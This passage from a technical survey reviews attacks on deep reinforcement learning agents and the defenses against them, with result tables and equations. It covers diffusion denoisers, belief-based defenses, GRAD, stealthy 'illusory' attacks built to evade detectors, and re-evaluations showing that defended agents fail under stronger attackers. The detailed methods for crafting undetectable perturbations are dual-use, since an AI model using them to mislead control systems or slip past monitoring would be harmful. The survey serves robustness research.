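| Walker2d | −38 | 3,980 / 1,393 | 3,819 / 1,430 |
| HalfCheetah | 274 | 7,634 / 3,765 | 6,294 / 4,617 |
| Ant | −351 | 5,538 / 1,042 | 5,313 / 3,765 |
| Humanoid | 396 | 4,429 / 1,695 | 4,108 / 2,719 |

The denoiser helped the PPO agents on every task and kept at least 95 percent of their natural return, but ATLA was more robust on four of the five tasks. Xiong and colleagues call their defense comparable to ATLA because they also count agents trained with TD3, an improved version of DDPG. The defended TD3 agents beat ATLA on four tasks, but some of that lead comes from a stronger starting policy. On HalfCheetah, for example, the defended TD3 agent had a natural return of 8,935.

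Denoising is especially attractive for offline reinforcement learning, because an agent that learns from a fixed dataset and never interacts with the environment cannot practice against an attacker in the usual way. *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) therefore trains a diffusion model to recover a robot's true state from the perturbed observation and recent history. Errors can accumulate because the recovered states become part of the history for later steps. Yang and Xu designed the training to limit this.

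*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) points out that DMBP requires the user to choose the number of diffusion steps for each type and strength of noise, and that it works poorly if it does not start from the true initial state. Both weaknesses matter against a real attacker, who would not reveal the perturbation budget and might already be active at the first step.

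### Attackers that know about the denoiser

An attacker who knows about a denoiser can attack the denoiser and the policy as one system. Xiong and colleagues tested such attacks, which were also designed to avoid triggering the detector. The largest loss was 28 percent, on Ant. But in 23 of the 40 tests, the agent's return was higher than under the original attack. An attacker who knows more can always use the original attack, so these increases mean that the search for a better attack failed and are not evidence that the defense is strong.

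Diffusion models are particularly hard to test. Attackers who cannot compute gradients through a denoiser often assume that it leaves its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which studies image denoisers outside reinforcement learning, found that this works against simple filters but much less well against diffusion models, which alter even clean images substantially. A diffusion defense may therefore withstand a gradient attack only because the attacker's gradients were wrong. The study also found that denoisers rarely restore the original input and more often just smooth the perturbation.

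Sun and Zheng later helped build an attack that defeats their own defense. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to generate realistic false frames, steering them toward ones that trigger harmful actions. One version, SHIFT-O, stays close to the real history but changes important details, such as whether a pedestrian is on a crosswalk. Another version, SHIFT-I, shows the agent a consistent but imaginary sequence of events. The attacker has access to the policy and all its defenses.

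In Freeway, DP-DQN scored about 29 under PGD and PA-AD attacks at 15/255. Its score fell to 21.8 under SHIFT-O and to 10.6 under SHIFT-I, where an ordinary DQN scored 12.2. In Pong, DP-DQN lost nearly every point under both SHIFT attacks, and DMBP scored −14.0 under SHIFT-O and −20.6 under SHIFT-I.

These false frames lie outside the usual ℓ∞ ball, so the results do not contradict the earlier scores under bounded attacks. But they show that the denoisers relied on attacked frames looking unnatural, since a false frame that looks real has no noise to remove.

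### Adversarial counterfactual error

Beliefs can also be used only during training, so that the deployed agent stays fast. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, train the agent to avoid actions that would turn out badly if the observation were false. The adversarial counterfactual error is the policy's value if the observation is true, minus its value given a belief b about the true state. Their practical version adds up the difference in rewards over time:

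$$\delta(\hat s)=R(\hat s,a)-\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(\hat s')\big]$$

Suppose accelerating earns a reward of 1 if the road is as clear as it looks, and 0 if a car is hidden ahead. If the agent believes there is a hidden car with probability 0.3, accelerating adds 0.3 to the error. PPO then subtracts a multiple of the estimated error from the action's advantage. Because the agent also maximizes its natural return, it does not have to always assume the worst case.

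The belief depends only on the current observation, ŝ. The better of two versions, A3B, scores each nearby state s by how useful showing ŝ would be to an attacker in that state. The score is the change in the policy that showing ŝ would cause, divided by the largest change that a 50-step PGD attack can find from s. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so two states with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would get 69 and 31 percent. Scores normally cannot exceed 1, so no state gets more than about 2.7 times the probability of another, and the belief never becomes very precise.

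Each cell below gives the natural return, then the return under PA-AD.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 4,724 / 3,441 | 3,737 / 2,288 | 5,251 / 3,703 | 5,841 / 2,567 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,220 / 4,148 | 3,136 / 2,387 | 4,594 / 3,895 | 5,421 / 2,779 |
| A3B | 5,538 / 4,478 | 3,766 / 2,580 | 5,341 / 4,931 | 5,580 / 3,205 |

A3B did best under attack on all four tasks, with little or no loss of natural return. In a highway driving simulator, it scored 23.8 without an attack and 23.2 under MAD, while ordinary PPO fell from 24.8 to 13.6. However, Belaire and colleagues trained each PA-AD attacker for only 500 episodes. In the 2022 tests by Liang and colleagues, a RADIAL agent with the same natural return on Walker2d fell to 1,395 under the strongest attack, compared with 3,703 in Belaire and colleagues' tests. Their attackers were probably too weak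 to show how low A3B's return could go.

### Whether the protection comes from training or from acting

Sun and Zheng's method uses the worst-case rule both in the learning target and when the agent acts. If training alone made the Q-values robust, the deployed agent could drop the belief and take the action with the highest Q-value. In November 2026, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng tested this in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* by comparing the original method with PB-GT, which also uses the worst-case rule to collect experience under attack but learns with the ordinary Q-learning target. They evaluated both sets of Q-values with the worst-case rule and with the ordinary greedy rule.

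The main test used a 5 × 5 grid on which the attacker could shift the agent's apparent position by one cell. Gold was worth 10, a bomb −10 and each step −1, with a limit of 1,000 steps. The researchers repeated the training with 500 random seeds and tested each agent against 21 learned attackers, six of which could see the agent's belief. The last column gives the lowest return for each seed, whether under attack or not, averaged over all seeds.

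| Learned Q-values | Rule when acting | Natural return | Three attackers trained against this combination | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Greedy | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | Worst-case | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| PB-GT | Worst-case | −732 | −611 | −848 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 7 | −564 | −950 |

Switching from the greedy rule to the worst-case rule raised the lowest return by 231 for the pessimistic Q-values and by 102 for the PB-GT values, and it helped on 90 and 76 percent of the seeds, respectively. The pessimistic target added 104 when the agent used the worst-case rule, but nothing when it acted greedily. Most of the protection therefore came from the worst-case rule, although the pessimistic target made that rule more effective. Experience under attack did little by itself, since the greedy PB-GT agent was barely more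 robust than an ordinary one.

None of these agents did well in absolute terms. A return of −744 means that the agent typically wandered for hundreds of steps. The full method did almost as badly without an attack, and about 70 percent of those episodes reached the step limit. The worst-case rule caused this, since the same Q-values gave a median return of 7 when the agent acted greedily without an attack.

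The line example explains why. Accurate readings left an average of 3.6 cells in the belief, compared with 2.5 under attack, and the agent would not approach the gold while any of those cells might be next to the bomb. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that the loss was so large because an error of one cell is large on such a small map, but they did not test a larger one.

The full method did better against its own attackers (−435) than with no attack (−687). An attacker can always show the true cell, so an optimal attacker would have held the return to −687 or less. The learned attackers were therefore far from optimal, although seeing the belief made them much stronger. Against attackers that could not see it, the full method's return was −159.

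On a continuous version of the grid, the worst-case rule reduced performance much less, averaged over five seeds. The agent's belief was a box that always contained the true position, and the agent checked nine points in it.

| Learned Q-values | Rule when acting | Natural return | Search attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Worst-case | 2.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | 4.4 | −15.4 | −15.1 |
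| PB-GT | Worst-case | 4.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 4.6 | −17.0 | −17.6 |

The pessimistic target brought no measurable benefit here. In a separate ten-seed comparison, an agent that used the worst-case rule without memory scored −26 under the search attack, worse than an ordinary agent. The rule worked only when the agent's history had narrowed its belief about the true state.

In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and can score at most 500. The full method scored 500 without an attack and 459 under a search attack, compared with 500 and 300 for an ordinary DQN. The greedy PB-GT agent scored 418 and 134. The researchers did not test PB-GT with the worst-case rule, but they added the rule to an ordinary DQN without further training. That agent scored 500 both with and without the attack. It did worse when the pole sensors had a constant error, a kind of error that an agent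 cannot detect from its belief. Under the worst such error, it averaged 429, compared with 179 for the greedy agent. When the budget doubled to 0.10, its score fell to 140 in a test with two seeds.

Choosing an action with the worst-case rule took 6.8 times as long as choosing greedily on the small grid, 2.3 times as long on the continuous grid and 34 times as long in CartPole. Venkatesh and colleagues propose using the rule only when the belief is large or the best actions have similar values, but they have not tested this.

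A more serious obstacle is that the boxes in both continuous tasks relied on the exact equations of motion. With a learned particle belief instead, the CartPole agent scored only 132 without an attack and 11 against a learned attacker.

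## The view that the attacker's behavior over time must be modeled

A belief built from past observations helps most when the false observations change abruptly, and the standard attacker can change them abruptly at every step because it chooses each perturbation from the current state alone. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) argued in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* that real disturbances rarely behave this way. A strong wind, for example, does not reverse direction from one moment to the next, and an agent trained to withstand such reversals may be needlessly cautious. In other ways, the standard attacker is too weak. It doesn't remember what it has shown the agent, so it can't sustain a deception, and it has no reason to avoid detection.

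Restricting the attacker's options can only make the defender's task easier, because an agent that withstands the optimal standard attacker also withstands any restricted version of it. Giving the attacker more information can only make the task harder. This holds for optimal attackers, but the trained attackers in experiments sometimes do more damage with a restriction than without it.

### Perturbations that change gradually

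Let $p_t=\hat s_t-s_t$ be the perturbation at step t. A temporally coupled attacker has to respect two limits:

$$\|p_t\|\le\epsilon,\qquad \|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\epsilon$$

The first is the usual budget, and the second limits how much the perturbation can change between steps. Liang and colleagues usually set $\bar\epsilon$ to a fifth of ε, which gives 0.015 on Hopper, where ε = 0.075. The table applies this limit to a single coordinate.

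| Perturbation at successive steps | Largest change | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075, −0.075, 0.075, −0.075 | 0.150 | No |
| 0, 0, 0.075, 0 | 0.075 | No |
| 0.015, 0.030, 0.045, 0.060, 0.075 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 0.075, 0.075, 0.075, 0.075 | 0 | Yes |

The limit rules out rapid reversals and attacks on isolated steps, but still allows a constant error. The limit is also fairly mild in physical terms, since a complete reversal takes ten steps, or 0.08 seconds on Hopper. At $\bar\epsilon=2\epsilon$ it has no effect, because no two perturbations within the budget can differ by more than $2\epsilon$.

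An agent with memory should handle this attacker more easily, because the change between two observations is accurate to within $\bar\epsilon$ instead of $2\epsilon$. The agent can therefore estimate its motion well even when its position reading is wrong.

In experiments, however, gradual attacks often did more damage. When Liang and colleagues attacked a WocaR-RL agent, the attack worked well with a limit of 0.02, and the agent's return rose as they loosened the limit. A looser limit permits every attack that a tighter one permits, so the less restricted attackers must have missed better attacks. The returns measured under standard attacks were therefore too optimistic for this agent. The tighter limit probably helped by giving the attacker fewer options to search.

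### GRAD's growing population

Liang and colleagues proposed a defense called GRAD, which adapts a method from game theory known as policy space response oracles. Alternating training keeps only the latest agent and the latest attacker. GRAD keeps all of them and repeats five steps:

1. The program plays every agent against every attacker and records the average returns in a table.
2. It treats the table as a game and computes an equilibrium, which is a set of probabilities for each side such that neither side could gain by changing its own.
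3. A new agent trains with PPO against attackers drawn with these probabilities.
4. A new attacker trains against agents drawn in the same way. For observation attacks, it is a PA-AD attacker that respects the limit on change.
5. Both join the population.

In the three-state example, alternating training could cycle forever between two ways of reading the attacker's false labels, while GRAD would keep both. Starting from S1, each reading earns the agent 100 against one of the two attackers and 0 against the other. At equilibrium the agent therefore uses each reading half the time and earns 50 on average against either attacker.

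Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium when episodes have a fixed length and the agent has finitely many actions. It must eventually do so because every round before then adds a new deterministic policy, and there are only finitely many. The proof offers little reassurance in practice because the number of policies can be extremely large, each new policy is assumed to be almost the best possible reply, and the robots in the experiments have continuous actions.

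The experimental results were better than one would expect from the theory. Under gradual attacks on five MuJoCo robots, GRAD's average return was 45 percent higher than that of the strongest earlier defense. The comparison included a version of PA-ATLA that, like GRAD, had trained against gradual attacks. GRAD was also more robust to standard attacks than the earlier defenses.

In a further test, the attacker's new perturbation had to stay close to the average of its last ten, instead of only the last one:

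| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 2,334 | 2,137 | 3,669 | 2,689 | 1,573 |
| WocaR-RL | 2,256 | 2,619 | 4,228 | 3,229 | 2,017 |
| GRAD | 2,869 | 3,134 | 4,439 | 3,617 | 2,736 |

GRAD's lead here ranged from 5 percent on HalfCheetah to 36 percent on Humanoid. WocaR-RL's returns on the first four robots are within 6 percent of its lowest returns under standard attacks in the 2022 tests. WocaR-RL thus seems to handle this attacker about as well as the standard one it was built for.

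Some of GRAD's advantage may come from longer training. It used 10 million steps on the three simpler robots and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, while the ATLA agents used 2 million and 10 million. Training on one graphics card took about 20 hours for the simpler robots and 40 for the others.

*TCRL* tested a looser limit on agents that must keep a safety cost low, such as a penalty for leaving a marked track. In this version, the limit grows with every perturbation:

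$$\bar\epsilon_t=\bar\epsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\,\|p_{t-1}\|$$

With α = 0.1, a starting limit of 0.015 and a constant perturbation of 0.075, the limit reaches 0.15 after 18 steps, after which only the ordinary budget restricts the attacker.

The next table gives the safety cost, where lower is better, for two agents. One was trained against a standard attacker that maximizes the cost, and the other was trained with TCRL.

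| Task | Standard training, standard attack | Standard training, coupled attack | TCRL, standard attack | TCRL, coupled attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 8.6 | 25.3 | 15.6 | 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 4.6 | 29.3 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Car-Run | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Standard training carried over to the coupled attack in the two car tasks but not in the two ball tasks. Coupling may not be the only reason, because the coupled attacker also tried to lower the reward. It did this badly against TCRL, whose agents earned more reward under the attack than without it on all four tasks (900 compared with 760 on Car-Run). The coupled attacker was therefore far from optimal, which may partly explain TCRL's low costs.

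### Attackers with memory

Memory can help an attacker only when the agent also has memory, such as an LSTM or a belief, because the harm done by a false observation then depends on what the agent already remembers. The standard learned attacker sees the true state but not the agent's memory, so the published returns of LSTM agents under attack may be too high. In the gridworld tests of belief-based agents, attackers that could see the agent's belief were much stronger than those that could not.

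He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, built an attacker that chooses each perturbation based on a long history of states, actions and perturbations. The attacker is a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, and it processes several lengths of history at once. It learns from recorded attacks, and its training favors perturbations that did more damage than usual in their situation.

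The table gives the agents' scores in Breakout. The Skip, S-T and EDGE attacks concentrate on selected frames. In the black-box tests, the attacker prepared its perturbations on a substitute agent.

| Attack | DQN, white-box | PPO, white-box | DQN, black-box | PPO, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 356 | 427 | 356 | 427 |
| FGSM | 34 | 41 | 118 | 130 |
| Skip | 31 | 38 | 88 | 95 |
| S-T | 58 | 44 | 68 | 69 |
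| EDGE | 43 | 50 | 57 | 61 |
| PA-AD | 46 | 66 | 98 | 100 |
| Transformer with memory | 7 | 7 | 28 | 20 |

The transformer clearly did the most damage of these attacks, but its memory may not be the reason. Atari agents usually receive only the last four frames, so the attacker's long history should matter little. TSGE, another learned attack, ignores past perturbations, yet it reduced DQN's white-box score to about the same level (6.4, compared with 6.6 for the transformer). The PA-AD result is also suspicious, because PA-AD plans ahead and typically uses FGSM, so it should normally do at least as much damage as FGSM alone.

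He and colleagues also attacked agents protected by adversarial training, by a smoothness penalty and by a defense based on a Stackelberg game. They report that their attack still lowered the returns of the adversarially trained agents, while FGSM, Skip and S-T had little effect on them. A defense that withstands simple attacks may therefore still fail against a stronger learned one, whether that attack is stronger because it uses memory or because it was trained better.

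### Attackers that can strike only a few times

An attacker who has to break into a well-protected sensor may manage it only briefly. The Bellman equation for the optimal attacker can find the best moments to strike if it also tracks the number of strikes left, k:

$$\tilde V(s,k)=\min\Big\{G(s,s,k),\ \min_{\hat s\in B(s)}G(s,\hat s,k-1)\Big\}$$

$$G(s,\hat s,j)=\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s',j)\big]$$

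The attacker can either show the true state and save the strike, or use the strike now. When no strikes remain (k = 0), it can only show the true state. With N strikes, the problem has N + 1 times as many states as before, which is far fewer than the number of possible schedules.

This restriction helps the defender, and an agent robust to constant attacks is also robust to intermittent ones. How much it helps depends on the number of attacks. Lin and colleagues found that attacking a quarter of the steps was as harmful as attacking all of them. In Breakout, Skip reduced DQN's score slightly more than FGSM did. The restriction helps an agent substantially only if the attacker misses most of the steps that matter.

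*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* draws a lesson for training from the same fact. On open ground, an agent can lose nearly all its sight and still recover, but on a narrow bridge the same attack makes the crossing impossible. A fixed attack strength is therefore too weak in some places or too destructive in others. The paper instead adjusts the strength so that the best reply to the attack can still earn:

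$$Q^{\text{attacked}}(s,a)\ \ge\ Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big[Q^{\text{natural}}(s,a)-Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big]$$

If an action is worth 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst attack, setting α = 0.3 ensures that a value of at least 44 is still achievable. Agents trained with intermediate values of α withstood a wider range of attack strengths than agents trained at one fixed strength or at random strengths.

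### Illusory attacks

An agent with a detector, like the one Xiong and colleagues placed in front of their policy, can respond to an attack by stopping or switching to another sensor. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, asked how much damage an attacker could do without giving the agent any sign of an attack. Let $P_0$ be the probability distribution of the agent's observations and actions over a whole episode without an attack, and $P_\nu$ the distribution under attacker ν. An illusory attack solves:

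$$\min_\nu\ \mathbb E[\text{return}]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0\,\|\,P_\nu)\le\tau$$

At τ = 0, the two distributions are identical, so no detector that relies on the agent's own experience can do better than guessing.

Their simplest example lasts one step. The environment starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the agent must choose the action that fits the state. An attacker that always shows the wrong state reduces the expected return from 1 to 0, but the agent then sees state 1 in two thirds of episodes instead of one third. A perfect illusory attacker always shows the wrong state in state 1 but does so only half the time in state 2. The agent then sees state 2 with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3, the same as without an attack. The attack misleads the agent in two thirds of episodes and reduces its expected return to 1/6.

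The attack depends on the agent's uncertainty. If the agent knew the starting state and the environment had no randomness, the agent could predict every true observation and detect any false one.

On standard control tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues built perfect illusory attacks without any learning. The attacker shows the agent the mirror image of the true starting state, which is an equally likely start, and then simulates how the environment would respond to the agent's actions from there. The resulting observations are physically consistent but don't track the environment's true state. They can differ from the true observations by far more than the usual perturbation budget allows.

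A second kind of attack is trained with reinforcement learning to stay within a budget, with a penalty for observations that do not follow from the previous observation and action. The table compares both kinds with SA-RL. Each cell gives the return and the share of episodes that a detector flagged. The budget for SA-RL and the learned illusory attack is 0.2 in the ℓ2 norm.

| Task | No attack | SA-RL | Learned illusory | Perfect illusory |
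|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 / 3% | −1,387 / 100% | −980 / 4% | −1,205 / 3% |
| CartPole | 500 / 3% | 9 / 100% | 11 / 4% | 30 / 3% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 / 3% | −1,644 / 100% | −241 / 0% | 6 / 3% |
| Hopper | 958 / 3% | −762 / 96% | −261 / 2% | 679 / 3% |

The learned illusory attacks did less damage than SA-RL attacks but almost never triggered the detector. In a small study, ten participants watched short clips of CartPole and Pendulum. They marked 81 percent of the clips with SA-RL attacks as suspicious, but only 32 percent of those with illusory attacks, about the same as the 34 percent of normal clips they marked.

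The learned attacks may be easier to detect than they appear from these figures, because Franzmeyer and colleagues tuned them to the sensitivity of this detector. On HalfCheetah, the detector flagged 3 percent of normal episodes but no attacked ones. The attacked episodes were apparently more regular than normal ones, and another detector might flag them for that.

Staying hidden further restricts the attacker, so an agent that withstands every attack within the budget also withstands illusory attacks. A defense that relies on detection, however, loses most of its usefulness against them. The agent can also rule out fewer possible states when forming a belief, because the attacker avoids the inconsistencies that would eliminate them. If the attacker can also remember the agent's whole history, the defender's problem is even harder, and finding the best policy is intractable even when the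 agent knows the attacker's strategy.

Existing defenses were weak at these budgets. Against ordinary attacks at a budget of 0.2, randomized smoothing improved performance by 15 percent on average, and ATLA improved it by 8 percent. Franzmeyer and colleagues did not test either defense against illusory attacks. Work on the standard attacker has mostly not addressed the problem. In 2025, for example, Nakanishi and colleagues treated timed and stealthy attacks as a separate line of research, concerned with making attacks efficient and hard to detect.

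### Choosing a policy after the attack begins

If real attacks are often weak, rare or absent, an agent that always prepares for the worst attack gives up reward unnecessarily. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, proposed training several policies and letting the agent learn from its returns which one suits the attacker it faces.

They measure success by regret. Let J(π, ν) be the expected return of policy π against attacker ν. Over T episodes, in which the agent uses policies $\pi^t$ and meets attackers $\nu^t$, the regret is:

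$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi,\nu^t)-J(\pi^t,\nu^t)\big]$$

Suppose a fast policy earns a reward of 6,000 per episode without an attack and 1,000 under one, while a cautious policy earns 4,000 either way. If an attack occurs in 20 of 100 episodes, the fast policy earns 500,000 in total and the cautious one 400,000. An agent that always uses the cautious policy has a regret of 100,000, or 1,000 per episode.

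No efficient algorithm can keep regret low compared with every possible policy. Liu and colleagues prove this with an attacker that always shows the same meaningless observation. The agent must then guess the right sequence of actions, and with two actions and 20 steps there are more than a million sequences. The agent can, however, compete with the best policy in a small set of K policies. It draws one for each episode, with probabilities that favor policies that have earned more so far. With rewards between 0 and 1 and episodes of H steps, this method, called EXP3, guarantees:

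$$\frac{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Regret}(T)]}{T}\ \le\ 2H\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{T}}+\mathrm{Gap}$$

The gap is the most that any policy outside the set could gain over the best policy inside it, against any attacker. With five policies and 800 episodes, the first term is still 20 percent of the highest possible return. Reducing it to 1 percent would take about 322,000 episodes. A larger set can reduce the gap but slows the search.

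Training should therefore add only policies that improve the set. A policy is dominated, and so not worth adding, if some mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. In the example, a policy that earned 4,500 without an attack and 2,000 under one would be dominated, because choosing the fast and cautious policies equally often gives 5,000 and 2,500. A policy that earned 5,500 and 3,000 would not be dominated. To find policies that are not dominated, the program trains each new policy together with an attacker, searching for the pair that gives the new policy its largest advantage over the existing set. The attacker reveals a situation that the existing set handles poorly, which need not be the worst attack.

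Liu and colleagues also prove that some problems need at least $2^H$ policies, though the proof only guarantees that a smaller set loses at least a quarter of one step's reward. On the MuJoCo robots, three policies were enough to beat the earlier methods.

The main tests used five policies. The attackers knew these policies and trained on the assumption that the agent would settle on its best response to the attack. The researchers also let an agent choose among ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL, to separate the benefit of choosing from the benefit of the new policies. Each cell gives the natural return, then the lowest return under attack.

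| Task | WocaR-RL | Choice of three earlier agents | Non-dominated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 / 2,390 | 3,624 / 2,442 | 3,652 / 2,526 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 / 2,722 | 4,193 / 3,158 | 6,319 / 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 / 4,269 | 6,294 / 4,328 | 7,095 / 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 / 3,164 | 5,617 / 3,246 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

Under attack, the new policies helped a lot on Walker2d and Ant, but barely on Hopper and HalfCheetah. (A second table in the paper gives 4,239 for the set on Walker2d under PA-AD, but this is probably a copying error, because the score and its standard deviation both match those of WocaR-RL's best run.) The set also made training more reliable. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the best of 21 WocaR-RL runs did slightly better under PA-AD than the best set, but the typical run did worse.

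Liu and colleagues also switched a PA-AD attack on and off in Ant, either at regular intervals or at random. The adaptive agent had a higher average return than the fixed agents in every version. It took about twice as long to train as PA-ATLA or WocaR-RL.

The agent needed up to 800 episodes to identify its best policy, which would take about 11 hours on HalfCheetah. It also needs accurate information about its reward. But Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that a deployed agent can judge its reward only from what it observes, so the attacker can falsify the returns the agent uses to choose a policy.

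## Whether measured robustness survives stronger attacks

Nearly every defense is published with its returns under attack, and those figures depend on how well the evaluators searched for attacks. In 2025 and 2026, two research groups repeated the standard robot tests with more attackers and new ways of training them. Some agents kept most of their return, but others that had looked robust failed almost completely.

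### Why a test can only overstate robustness

Let T be the set of attackers that a researcher tries against a policy π, and let N be the set of all attackers that respect the budget. If J(π, ν) is the expected return under attacker ν, then:

$$\min_{\nu\in T}J(\pi,\nu)\ \ge\ \min_{\nu\in N}J(\pi,\nu)$$

A test estimates a policy's lowest return under the attackers tried, which is an upper bound on its return under the optimal attacker. Trying another attacker can lower this bound but never raise it. If one attacker makes a robot fall at once, no later test can show that the robot was safe, but if a hundred attackers leave its return at 4,000, the next one may still lower it further.

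Tests also overstate robustness by different amounts for different agents, so they can rank agents in the wrong order. The worst measured return rises whether a defense removes an agent's bad reactions to perturbed observations or only makes them harder for a particular attack to find.

Random variation between episodes makes a policy look less robust than it is, because researchers take the lowest of many noisy averages. If returns have a standard deviation of 900, an average over 20 episodes has a standard error of about 200. The lowest average among 70 equally strong attackers would be about 480 too low. An error of that size can affect a close comparison, but it can't explain a fall from 4,000 to 300.

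### The same agents under better attacks

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports six attacks on agents trained without any defense. MAD looks for the largest change in the agent's action, RS uses a critic that the attacker trains, and SA-RL and PA-AD train the attacker by reinforcement learning.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Critic attack | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
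|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,923 | 2,035 | 1,763 | 756 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,584 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 4,463 | 3,281 | 918 | 1,049 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 5,329 | 4,696 | 1,768 | 1,097 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

On Walker2d, the undefended agent kept 97 percent of its return under MAD, so a researcher who used only that attack would have concluded that the agent needed no defense. The strongest attack also varies by task, since SA-RL did far more damage than PA-AD on Hopper and far less on Ant.

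The returns of defended agents also fell under stronger attacks. The next table shows the lowest return for two kinds of agent in each of three papers, by Zhang and colleagues (2020 and 2021) and Liang and colleagues (2022). The agents' natural returns match across the papers, apart from rounding, which suggests that the trained agents were the same in all three. The 2021 tests added the SA-RL attack, and the 2022 tests added PA-AD.

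| Agent | Task | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | Hopper | 1,224 | 1,076 | 856 |
| SA-PPO | Walker2d | 2,076 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| SA-PPO | HalfCheetah | – | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| SA-PPO | Ant | – | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | Hopper | – | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | Walker2d | – | 3,239 | 1,224 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | HalfCheetah | – | 4,806 | 2,576 |
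| ATLA with memory and penalty | Ant | – | 3,765 | 220 |

The reported robustness of the ATLA agent on Ant fell by 94 percent within a year, although the agent had not changed. The SA-PPO agent on Walker2d appeared to improve in 2021, but only because the newer tests missed an attack that older tests had found. The fair figure for an agent is the lowest that anyone has measured, so the SA-PPO agent's figure in 2021 was still 2,076.

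### The 2025 re-evaluation

Nakanishi and colleagues re-tested the main PPO defenses when they introduced their own method, VALT. They retrained each defense with its published code and tested the median of eight training runs over 20 episodes per attack. They trained about seventy SA-RL and PA-AD attackers with PPO, the usual algorithm for these attacks, and four more of each kind with SAC. Each cell gives the natural return, then the lowest return under attack.

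| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,917 / −128 | 3,018 / 871 | 3,895 / 540 | 5,628 / −404 |
| PPO with smoothness penalty | 5,613 / 2,839 | 3,617 / 1,528 | 4,323 / 281 | 5,543 / 3,196 |
| ATLA | 5,082 / 3,504 | 3,484 / 1,806 | 3,948 / 2,359 | 5,433 / 2,408 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,137 / 3,235 | 2,522 / 1,020 | 3,370 / 1,625 | 5,350 / 2,700 |
| WocaR-PPO | 4,388 / 1,566 | 3,689 / 1,575 | 4,579 / 3,791 | 5,501 / −637 |

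The most striking result is on Walker2d, where the agent with the smoothness penalty kept a return of 4,101 under the SA-RL attacker trained with PPO, but only 293 when the attacker was trained with SAC. For PA-AD, the returns were 3,967 and 281. The attackers had the same budget and goal, and differed only in the learning algorithm. The return of 293 has a standard deviation of 900, about what would result if the robot fell almost at once in 19 of the 20 episodes and walked normally in the other.

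Including the SAC attackers drops this agent from first to last among the five on Walker2d, though its gap to ordinary PPO is within the noise. RS, both PPO-trained attackers and a gradient attack had all left its score between 3,967 and 4,162. Close agreement between several attacks is therefore weak evidence that they have found the worst case.

A careful test needs attackers trained with both SAC and PPO, because neither algorithm always produces the stronger one. Across the 20 results in the table, SAC-trained attackers did the most damage in nine, PPO-trained attackers in nine and RS in two. On Hopper, SAC-trained attackers weren't the strongest against any of the five agents. A version of VALT-SOFT without the smoothness penalty scored 3,244 there against an SA-RL attacker trained with SAC, but 650 against one trained with PPO.

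WocaR-PPO had the opposite pattern to the agent with the smoothness penalty. It was the most robust of the five agents on Walker2d and the least robust on Ant, where its return was 5,501 without an attack, 4,821 under RS and −637 under PA-AD trained with SAC. In 2022, Liang and colleagues had reported a lowest return of 3,164 on Ant, but their agent had an LSTM, which gave it memory, and Nakanishi and colleagues used the version without memory. The result refutes the claim that the worst-case critic alone makes an agent robust on Ant, but it doesn't rule out that an agent with both the critic and memory is robust.

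Memory may also explain why the smoothness penalty did so well on Ant, with a return of 3,196 compared with −1,296 for the SA-PPO agent from the 2022 tests. Nakanishi and colleagues gave their version an LSTM and suspect that this made it more robust. But the attackers had no access to that memory, so a weaker attack may account for some of the improvement.

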